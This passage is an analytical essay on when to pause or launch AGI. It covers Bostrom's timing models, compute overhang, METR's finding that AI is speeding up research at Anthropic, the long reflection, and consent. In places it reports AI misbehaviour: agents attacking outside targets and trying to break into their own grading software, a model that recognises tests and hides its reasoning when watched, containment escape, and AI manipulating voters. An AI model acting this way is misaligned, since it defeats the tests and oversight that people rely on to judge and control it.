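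In both models, society survives discovering a harm and can respond to it. This fits fraud, job losses and many cyberattacks, and for such harms Gans's argument for learning through use is often persuasive. It does not fit a superintelligence that kills everyone, because the discovery would come too late to help. For that danger, information has to come from research on weaker systems or from tests of a new system before anyone gives it much freedom. Tests carry some risk too. OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during an evaluation.

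Building a system can also provide different information from releasing it. Researchers may need to build a powerful system before they can study how it fails, even if they learn little more by releasing it to the public. Bostrom's more elaborate timing models rely on this possibility.

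## When in development a pause buys the most safety

Most of the timing calculations so far assume that each year of waiting cuts launch risk by the same proportion. Bostrom doubts this because researchers can learn things from a finished AGI that they cannot learn from weaker systems. In a more complex model, he lets the rate of safety progress change when AGI arrives and calculates how long people should then wait before deploying it.

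### A burst of progress, then diminishing returns

The first phase of the model lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy. During this phase, launch risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year, depending on the scenario. The second phase lasts from then until launch, during which safety work goes through four stages.

| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
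|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 40% (31%) |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Bostrom expects the burst because researchers could run the real system in a closed environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the safety research. Progress would slow once they had solved the easiest problems. A system with a launch risk of 50 percent would fall to 35 percent after the four-month burst, 26 percent after the fast year and 20 percent five years later. Bostrom gives reasons for this pattern but no measurements, so the rates are assumptions.

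The next table shows the best length for a pause that begins when AGI exists. The percentages at the top are the risk of a launch today, and that risk falls during any years before AGI arrives. As before, Bostrom counts only people now alive, discounts at 3 percent a year, assumes life after launch is twice as good and includes mild caution. In the fourth row, risk falls by 10 percent a year instead of 5, both before AGI and in the slower stage after it.

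| Scenario | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI available today | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| AGI in 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| AGI in 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| AGI in 20 years, faster safety progress | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
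| AGI in 5 years, death rate then doubles | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| AGI in 5 years, death rate then falls to 1 in 1,400 a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 13.6 years |

The same few numbers recur because the best pause often ends when safety progress slows. Each rate of progress has its own launch threshold, the level of risk below which launching is better than waiting. Without the adjustment for caution, which lowers the thresholds somewhat, the threshold is about 3 percent during the burst, 12 percent during the fast year, 37 percent during the slower stage and 53 percent after that. If AGI were available today at a risk of 50 percent, the risk would still be 35 percent after the burst, so it would be better to keep waiting. A year later the risk would be 26 percent and progress would be much slower, so it would be better to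 launch.

The last two rows change how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom thinks near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by raising tensions between governments to the point of war. Doubling the death rate shortens some pauses but leaves a pause of 1.3 years at a starting risk of 50 percent. If medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at that risk would be 6.3 years. The discount rate also matters more when the death rate is that low. At a starting risk of 80 percent, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 percent lengthens the pause from 7.4 to 22.2 years.

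### Hurrying to AGI and stopping there

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the first phase. If AGI would normally arrive in ten years and the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, people now alive do best if developers build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It avoids years of deaths from ordinary causes and reaches the period of fastest safety progress sooner. The case for hurrying weakens as the starting risk rises. At 80 percent the best time to launch is in 7.2 years, and at 95 percent it is in ten.

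The two halves of this advice depend on different values. The next table is based on a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year before AGI, and a background hazard to civilisation of 0.1 percent a year.

| Plan | Launch risk | Chance that a person now alive lives to see a successful launch | Chance that civilisation reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 10 years, no pause | 30% | 55% | 69% |
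| AGI in 10 years, then a pause of 1.3 years | 16% | 64% | 83% |
| AGI at once, no pause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AGI at once, then a pause of 1.3 years | 26% | 72% | 74% |

Pausing after AGI exists improves the odds for both groups. Hurrying beforehand helps only people now alive, and only if the pause follows. Someone who counts every generation should take the full ten years to reach AGI, because a year of work before AGI cuts the risk by 5 percent, while a year late in the pause cuts it by only 2 percent. With Binder's formula and Bostrom's rates, the best launch date for that person would be about 63 years from now if AGI took ten years to arrive, and about 78 years from now if it arrived today.

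For people now alive, the case for hurrying also depends on whether developers would then pause. In the table, hurrying raises a person's chance of seeing a successful launch by about 8 percentage points if developers pause, and lowers it by about 5 if they don't. If hurrying doesn't change the chance of a pause, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 37 percent. But hurrying could reduce the chance of a pause if it led several rivals to reach AGI at about the same time.

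An AGI may also be dangerous before its release. Bostrom's model applies the risk only at launch, so it leaves out the chance that the system escapes or does serious harm while researchers study it. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the burst raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 65 percent. A 23 percent chance of catastrophe during those months would cancel the gain. At a starting risk of 20 percent, a 7 percent chance would be enough. The burst is therefore worth having only if researchers can already contain the system, which means developing containment methods before AGI exists.

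### Launching when the tests allow it

So far the planner has known the launch risk. In his last model, Bostrom assumes it could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, and that tests gradually show which is more plausible. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. If the risk at that moment is r, the system fails with probability r and otherwise passes. After each test, the planner multiplies the probability of each possible risk level by the chance of that result at that level, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

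Suppose AGI is available today and the average of the seven risks is 50 percent. The first test comes about two months into the burst, when safety work has reduced the average to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. A single pass is weak evidence, because a system with a 40 percent risk passes more often than it fails. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

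The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed launch date. If AGI is available today, the average wait under this rule is 1.4 years for a system whose true risk started at 1 percent, 4.9 years for one that started at 50 percent and 8.9 years for one that started at 99 percent. A planner who knew the risk was 1 percent would launch immediately, so the 1.4-year wait in that case comes entirely from not knowing the risk.

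Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. With AGI available today, the best fixed pause without tests is 3.9 years. Tests raise the average wait to about 5 years and lower the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If risk falls by 10 percent a year in the slower stage, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years, and tests shorten the average wait to 4.2 years and raise the average launch risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing leaves the planner better off in both cases, but the gain in expected value is below 4 percent in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, partly because he assumes that tests are rare and insensitive.

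Bostrom says the seven risk levels in this model apply when AGI first exists, but his results for later arrival dates match a calculation in which the levels apply today and fall until AGI arrives. This small mismatch doesn't affect the figures above.

A more serious limit is that, in the model, a system's chance of passing tests depends only on how dangerous it is. A dangerous system that recognised tests and behaved well during them could pass as often as a safe one, leading the planner to launch sooner. This worry is not only theoretical, since OpenAI agents tried to break into their own grading software in 2026. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

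### Whether an early pause builds up an overhang

A pause before AGI would come while safety progress is fairly slow, and Bostrom lists several ways it could backfire. If nothing visible came of it, people might refuse to pause again later, when a pause would do more good. It might also create an overhang, if chips and algorithms kept improving while governments barred larger training runs. Bostrom thinks the jump in capability when the pause ended could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer hardware could run superintelligence, and nobody could control its use.

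The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Let T be the length of the pause in years and f the share of normal progress in chips and algorithms that continues during it. When the pause ends, developers can jump ahead by fT years of progress, so the lasting delay is (1 − f)T. If half of normal progress continues during a four-year pause, the jump and the lasting delay are two years each. If all of it continues, the pause causes no lasting delay. Safety researchers still get four more years, but they have only old systems to study.

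Anthropic's recent decision to delay one training run by six weeks while continuing its research is a small example. Lifland reports that his group estimates, from its modelling, that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. On that estimate, the company would make up more than 90 percent of the six weeks.

Supporters of an early pause can answer that f depends partly on policy. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, which would leave much less to accumulate. It would also require a much more intrusive system of control, which Bostrom fears could make the future more totalitarian. A long pause might also slow hardware progress without any extra rules, because companies buy fewer advanced chips when they don't expect to use them for large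 training runs.

The jump also depends on how the pause ends. A government could raise the limit on training runs in steps and require tests at each step, so that people would still encounter the intermediate systems. This would work only if the government could enforce each limit on companies that already had the means to exceed it.

A late pause can produce an overhang too. While a developer holds back a finished AGI, chip factories keep running, so the developer could later run many more copies of it than it could have at the start. Bostrom's pauses are usually short enough to limit this. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a long pause, before or after AGI, that leaves research and chipmaking unrestricted, but a weaker objection to an early pause that restricts both and ends gradually.

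### How much safety a year buys

Both the multiphase model and the overhang argument depend on what researchers can learn from the systems they have. Amodei saw little to learn from the models of 2023 but describes current ones as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He therefore expects that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, do more testing, and work on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

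If "greatly" means cutting the risk roughly in half, Amodei's claim is close to Bostrom's second phase, in which the first 1.3 years remove 48 percent of the risk. But Amodei expects a reduction that large from systems that exist before AGI. He thinks something like Bostrom's burst may already be available.

Lifland expects it to take many years for researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for AI companies' plans to use AI in safety research, which he calls nebulous. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the time this work would take, so he concludes that a sufficient slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

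Amodei and Lifland could agree about the next two years and still disagree about how long to wait. Suppose launch risk is 20 percent and people want it down to 1 percent. If safety work halves the risk every year and a half, this takes about six and a half years. On Bostrom's schedule, the risk also falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, but reaching 1 percent takes about 110 years because progress slows so much. Waiting a year or two could therefore be extremely valuable and still leave a risk that many people would refuse to accept. In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. Lifland's argument does not assume a fixed risk either, only that reaching a very low one takes a long time.

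Researchers can't settle this by measuring the rate of safety progress directly, because they can't observe launch risk. They could count how often models misbehave in tests, but the count might fall because the models had become better at hiding misbehavior. They could also plant known faults in models and track what share safety teams find. This would measure a skill that matters, but only for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

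Asking people how much AI speeds up their work is easier but unreliable. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, respondents' median estimate was that AI tools had made them about three times as fast, but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A laboratory that relied on such answers to claim it had doubled its safety research might have achieved much less.

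### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The time left before AGI depends on how fast capabilities improve, and AI systems may already be affecting that pace. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR published its own analysis of Anthropic on 5 November, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its employees.

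METR relied mainly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

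METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

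In informal polls, employees estimated a much larger effect, with the company's best internal model making them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If AI makes 55 percent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process takes about half as long. The unchanged steps, such as waiting for a large training run to finish, then take up most of the remaining time.

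Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

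The technologist Ramez Naam had argued in September that no runaway acceleration was imminent. According to a summary by Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay, he said OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. He expected each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration to need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress had sped up.

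METR's findings count most against the last of these points. Naam wrote before METR published them, and much of the evidence for a faster pace comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise stayed on trend. The internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend. The acceleration was also larger than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

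A faster trend does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can invent such methods without much help from AI. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether a new trend had begun, because Mythos was a single data point and its gains might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power. METR could address that possibility at Anthropic because it had access to internal data that outsiders lacked.

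METR's findings do less to weaken Naam's points about diminishing returns. If each doubling of capability makes research x times as fast, but the next doubling requires y times as much work, each doubling takes y/x times as long as the one before. If x is 2, y is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7 months. All later doublings would occur within four years of the start, unless something outside the formula, such as a chip shortage, stopped them. If y is 3 instead, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though each doubling of capability still doubles the speed of research.

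One measured speedup cannot show which case applies. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before the speedup may have been unusually slow.

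AI could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI to become very good at AI research because, as in mathematics, it can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers people can check. Much of alignment lacks checkable answers, especially where a system might be hiding its aims.

If that happens, less safety work will have been done by the time AGI arrives. Suppose AGI was ten years away at the old pace, with a launch risk of 50 percent that fell by 5 percent a year. The risk would be about 30 percent when AGI arrived. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but not of safety work, AGI arrives in five years at a risk of about 39 percent. If it doubles both, the risk is again about 30 percent, but AGI arrives five years sooner. That last case is close to what Bostrom wants from the first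 phase. A government that wanted to offset the acceleration would need to know the speed of both kinds of research, but METR's index measures only capabilities.

Noahpinion doubts that slowing down would help much. Halving the rate of progress might postpone an explosive acceleration from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and alignment research would fall behind as soon as the acceleration began. This is a good argument against relying only on slowing down. But two extra years would help a great deal if safety research progressed as quickly as Amodei hopes, and Bostrom's late pause would halt development, so researchers would not have to keep up with a system that kept improving.

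The world is probably still in the first phase as Bostrom defines it, since AI mainly assists human researchers even at Anthropic. But present systems are already so useful for safety research that the end of that phase may be hard to see, which is a problem for any plan to move quickly and stop at the right moment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge. He thinks the driver has to stop, because slowing to 50 would not remove the danger. He aimed the comparison at Amodei, but it applies even more to a plan to speed up first. If progress doubles in speed, a warning sign that would have come a year before AGI comes only six months before it.

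## How long to deliberate before choices that cannot be undone, and who decides

Safety research might produce a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend, but people would still have to decide what to do with it. A government could use a perfectly obedient system to make a terrible decision permanent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore recommends that humanity proceed in three stages. It should first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then take as long as it needs to work out what is worth doing, a stage Ord calls the long reflection. It should wait until after that to try to fulfil its potential, for instance by spreading to other stars.

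William MacAskill, also a philosopher, discusses the same middle stage in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Past generations held moral views that now seem appalling, such as the acceptance of slavery, so people today are probably making serious moral mistakes too. If they fixed their present values permanently, nobody could correct those mistakes.

### What would wait, and for how long

Supporters of long deliberation want to postpone only choices that later generations could not reverse. Settling space may be one, since the first settlers could carry their values beyond anyone's reach. Other examples are permanently committing the whole world to one set of values or institutions, and giving AI authority that people could not take back. Ordinary science, medicine, business and politics would continue, and most people would not spend their time on philosophy.

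A long reflection therefore differs from a pause in AI training, which would come earlier and give researchers time to make AI safe. Someone could want superintelligence soon and still want a long reflection after it arrives.

It is not always clear which decisions the long reflection should postpone. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) quotes a definition from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute under which people might improve their cognitive abilities to help them reflect. But the online reference entry *Long reflection* lists cognitive enhancement among the decisions to postpone.

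Ord suggests deliberating for "centuries (or more)", the institute defines the period as lasting perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, suggested perhaps a million.

Binder's formula for the best launch point, h/(h + k), also roughly indicates when to stop deliberating. Here h is still the background hazard, and k is the rate at which deliberation reduces the chance that an irreversible choice would be a disastrous mistake. The next table gives the resulting waits, assuming that this chance is 50 percent today, that a disastrous choice is as bad as extinction, and that a good one makes the future safe. The rates of moral progress are invented.

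| Yearly fall in the chance of a disastrous choice | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 years | 85 years |
| 1% | 170 years | 620 years |
| 0.1% | Choose at once | 3,900 years |
| 0.01% | Choose at once | 17,000 years |

Very slow moral progress is not worth waiting for at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, but it justifies waiting for thousands of years in a much safer world. This is a good reason to reach safety first, as Ord recommends. Even then, humanity would have only about a one in three chance of surviving a million years if natural disasters caused extinction at a rate of one in 870,000 a year, the upper limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

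### Whether humanity could wait without getting stuck

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that waiting on this scale would require a world government. Irreversible changes are common, he points out, and they usually build up from many small choices that push in the same direction, until within a few decades nobody could afford to reverse them. No single authority decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them would now be enormously expensive. To prevent all such changes for centuries, a government would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

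Hanson also thinks the halt would change the people doing the reflecting. They would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever. People who needed one authority's permission to act would also have good reason to share its opinions, and they could not move to a country with different rules. They might learn less about ethics too, since people often change their moral views after seeing others live differently.

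Even a small yearly chance that a period of reflection becomes permanent matters over centuries. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance reaches 46 percent over 620 years. Someone who considers permanent reflection as bad as extinction should add that 0.1 percent to the background hazard, which shortens the best wait from 620 to about 170 years.

One reply, from a participant in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that Hanson does not aim for a future that is good by present human values. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of copied human minds. The participant thinks this economy would contain very little of what people now value, yet Hanson does not seem to find it undesirable. This may explain why the goal of the long reflection does not attract him, but it does not answer his objection to world government, which should also worry people with more ordinary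 values.

A better reply is to propose a more limited delay. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. MacAskill's practical advice is similar. He doubts that a full long reflection will happen and recommends a morally exploratory world, in which many societies try different ways of living and people can argue freely and move between them. He would delay only a few events that could lock in one set of values everywhere, such as the formation of a world government, the development of AGI or the first serious attempt to settle space.

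This looser version avoids a worldwide halt but gives less protection. Suppose 100 groups could start settling space, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that they all hold back is about 37 percent over one year and less than 1 percent over five. So a world with many independent groups still needs some common rules about the few choices that one group could make for everyone.

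### Lock-in by action and by inaction

People can lock in an outcome by acting, as when they give an AI system authority that cannot be revoked, or by failing to act. If governments never agree on rules for settling space, the first company to get there may decide the rules for them. A temporary ban on superintelligence can become permanent if the officials who enforce it gain enough power to keep it in place.

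MacAskill recognises that preventing lock-in may itself require some lock-in, which he calls the lock-in paradox. A society that wants to keep its values open to change may have to make certain institutions, such as protections for free speech, very hard to abolish.

*Long reflection* reports a similar objection to Ord's sequence of stages. Humanity may be unable to reach safety without making large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions it was supposed to postpone. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives an example in which superintelligence leads to the discovery of a weapon that anyone could build cheaply and use to destroy humanity. Preventing this might require intensive global surveillance or a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Either would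 make extinction less likely, but might be impossible to undo.

The objection makes it hard to treat safety and reflection as separate stages. A government considering a global surveillance system would have to weigh the danger the system removes against the choices it closes off. It could keep more choices open by giving the system a narrow purpose and an expiry date, though officials might later extend both.

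### A century of decisions in ten years

Ord's plan assumes that humanity can make its largest decisions slowly, but MacAskill now expects that it won't be able to unless people prepare. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years once it can do the work of human researchers, because the supply of research labour would grow so quickly. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, the cognitive work that AI models can do is increasing more than twentyfold every year, much faster than the number of human scientists could grow.

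MacAskill and Moorhouse think progress would be very rapid even without recursive self-improvement. They expect a century of progress in a decade even if companies soon stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

Such rapid progress would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that lead to these decisions "grand challenges". They include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings whose interests may matter morally.

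An intelligence explosion would speed up technology, but presidents would still need to sleep and parliaments would still need time to debate. The history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of how little time that could leave for decisions. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. If everything had happened ten times as fast, diplomats would have had about two years and four months to reach it, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

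The evidence for compression on this scale is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general. Both groups answered before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, a finding that might raise their estimates. But even a threefold speedup in AI is a much smaller claim than a tenfold speedup in all technology, because new medicines and machines also need physical tests and factories.

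MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should start preparing now, because they cannot always leave these challenges to future AI systems. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give a reason to settle some questions early. Nobody knows yet which country or company will build superintelligence first, so most of them would gain from agreeing to share the benefits, much as people gain from insuring their houses before they know whose will burn down. Once the winner is known, it has little reason to agree. Questions about how to use distant galaxies can wait much longer, as long as nobody claims the galaxies in the meantime.

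### Speed against wisdom

Bostrom and colleagues list features that a good plan for governing superintelligence would have. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those were before, rather than starting from one ethical theory.

Several items on the list conflict. It includes AI progress that is fast enough to benefit people now alive but careful enough to be safe. It also includes wise decision-makers who know the limits of their knowledge and can change their minds about fundamental questions instead of persisting with a catastrophic plan. But events may move so quickly that governments need to change constitutions at short notice and impose global rules much faster than countries usually negotiate treaties. A government that acts this fast has little time to discover that it is wrong. If it imposes the same rule everywhere, it also can't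 learn from countries that chose differently.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an alternative to faster government is the ability to slow development until decision-making can keep up. Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate, while technology advances ten times as fast as it used to. By the time the treaty is ready, the world has gone through as much technological change as it used to in 50 years. Diplomats could keep up by negotiating the treaty in six months, or governments could slow technology to its old pace. Slowing technology leaves more time to think, but it requires an authority that can control the pace worldwide. Such an authority could also make the delay permanent, as Hanson fears.

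### Asking AI for help

If AI makes decisions more urgent, it might also help people make them faster. AI systems could compare moral arguments, predict the effects of a policy or look for an agreement that rival governments would all accept. In 2024 the research project AI Impacts published the results of an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes.

How much time AI saves in making a decision depends on how much of the work it can do. Suppose a decision usually takes ten years, half for analysis and half for consultation and voting. AI that made the analysis ten times as fast would cut the total to five and a half years. But if technology also advanced ten times as fast, those five and a half years would bring as much change as 55 years did before. To keep up, people would have to let AI replace much of the consultation as well.

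Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that a superintelligence might be able to predict people's preferences, and how those preferences will change, without asking them to vote. Public participation would then no longer be necessary for gathering information or representing people's interests. It might still be valuable in itself, though some people might come to find it perverse if it only made decisions worse. Before reaching that point, a society would need very good reasons to believe that the AI was predicting its preferences correctly and not quietly replacing them.

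The main objection is that people cannot yet tell whether an AI adviser is honest. 80,000 Hours (2026), which gives career advice about global problems, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of the safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. A system that behaves differently under observation could give sound advice on small matters until people trusted it with a large one.

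An honest AI adviser might still be bad at ethics, and its users might not notice. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are not ready to build very powerful technologies because they lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that aligned AI would solve this by helping people think or by thinking for them. People can check a mathematical proof or wait to see whether a forecast comes true, but they have no comparable test for a theory of what makes a life good.

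AI advisers might also make opinion more uniform. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from language models with the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question. The middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent for the models and from 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older ones.

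This agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because developers train them on much of the same text and they may share the same errors. If a billion people asked them for advice, a mistake that would once have been one opinion among many could become the common view. Governments could reduce this danger by using AI mainly for tasks that people can check, such as finding contradictions in a draft treaty, and by comparing its advice with conclusions people reached without it.

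### Whether launch or delay needs consent

AI companies now make many of the decisions that could affect everyone. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Their most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view, but they disagreed about governance. A year later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *Bloomberg* on Insider.gr.

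His complaint is partly about consent. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation only on a patient who has agreed to it. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery overlooks the fact that most of the people at risk would have no say. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had earlier given the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would face the same risk of extinction as the people who built it.

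Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn conclude that people put at risk by the launch of an advanced AI system should receive a fair share of the benefits if it succeeds. They propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when compensation for the harm would be impossible. Extinction is the clearest case because it would leave nobody to compensate.

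If she has R years left and the launch risk is x, her share of a successful launch must include at least xR/(1 − x) extra years, or something she values equally, to leave her no worse off. With 65 years left, she would need about eight extra months at a risk of 1 percent and more than 16 extra years at a risk of 20 percent. But compensating her would not mean she had consented, just as a surgeon who operated on a stranger without asking could not excuse it with a generous payment.

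A rule that required everyone's consent to every risk would forbid almost everything, including flying aeroplanes, because each one creates a tiny risk for the people below it. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they give to others, could discourage useful experiments. Supporters of the consent argument therefore need a limit below which people may impose risks without asking. Most of them would place a 1 percent chance of killing everyone far above that limit.

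Accelerationists can reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. A launch with a 1 percent risk of killing everyone means 80 million deaths in expectation. A one-year delay could mean up to 62 million deaths, if superintelligence would have prevented every death that year. A patient with two years to live did not consent to a ten-year pause, just as the girl in Azerbaijan did not consent to a launch.

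Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so they may consider an unwanted launch worse than an unwanted delay. But a government that enforces a pause also stops others from trying to save people. A closer comparison is a drug regulator that keeps an untested drug off the market while patients die. Many countries accept such regulation but let some dying patients take the drug at their own risk. No government could make the same exception for superintelligence, because launching it for one patient would mean launching it for everyone.

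Individual consent therefore can't decide between launch and delay, since either would be imposed on people who object. The decision has to be collective, but it need not treat the two options equally. Voters can reverse a delay a year later but can't undo a failed launch, and the value of keeping that option open is a reason to require more than a simple majority for a launch. The drawback of requiring a larger majority is that people who die during the delay lose their chance to vote again. Children and future generations have no vote at all, and they have the most to lose from extinction.

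A vote also means little if the voters lack information or an AI system has manipulated them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that groups such as METR get access to AI companies only at the companies' discretion. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a more serious problem, a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved the deal. This would help only if people could trust the guardian, so it may be safer to hold the vote before anyone builds a super-persuader.

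### What researchers and the public say they want

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers since 2016. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Faster and slower development each received 34 percent, and the current pace received 29 percent.

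*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. According to The Decoder, about 35 percent preferred faster development, a similar share preferred slower development, and 27 percent were content with the current pace. Opinion had changed only a little since the previous survey. The clearest change was in the share who wanted development to go much slower, which rose from 5 to 9 percent.

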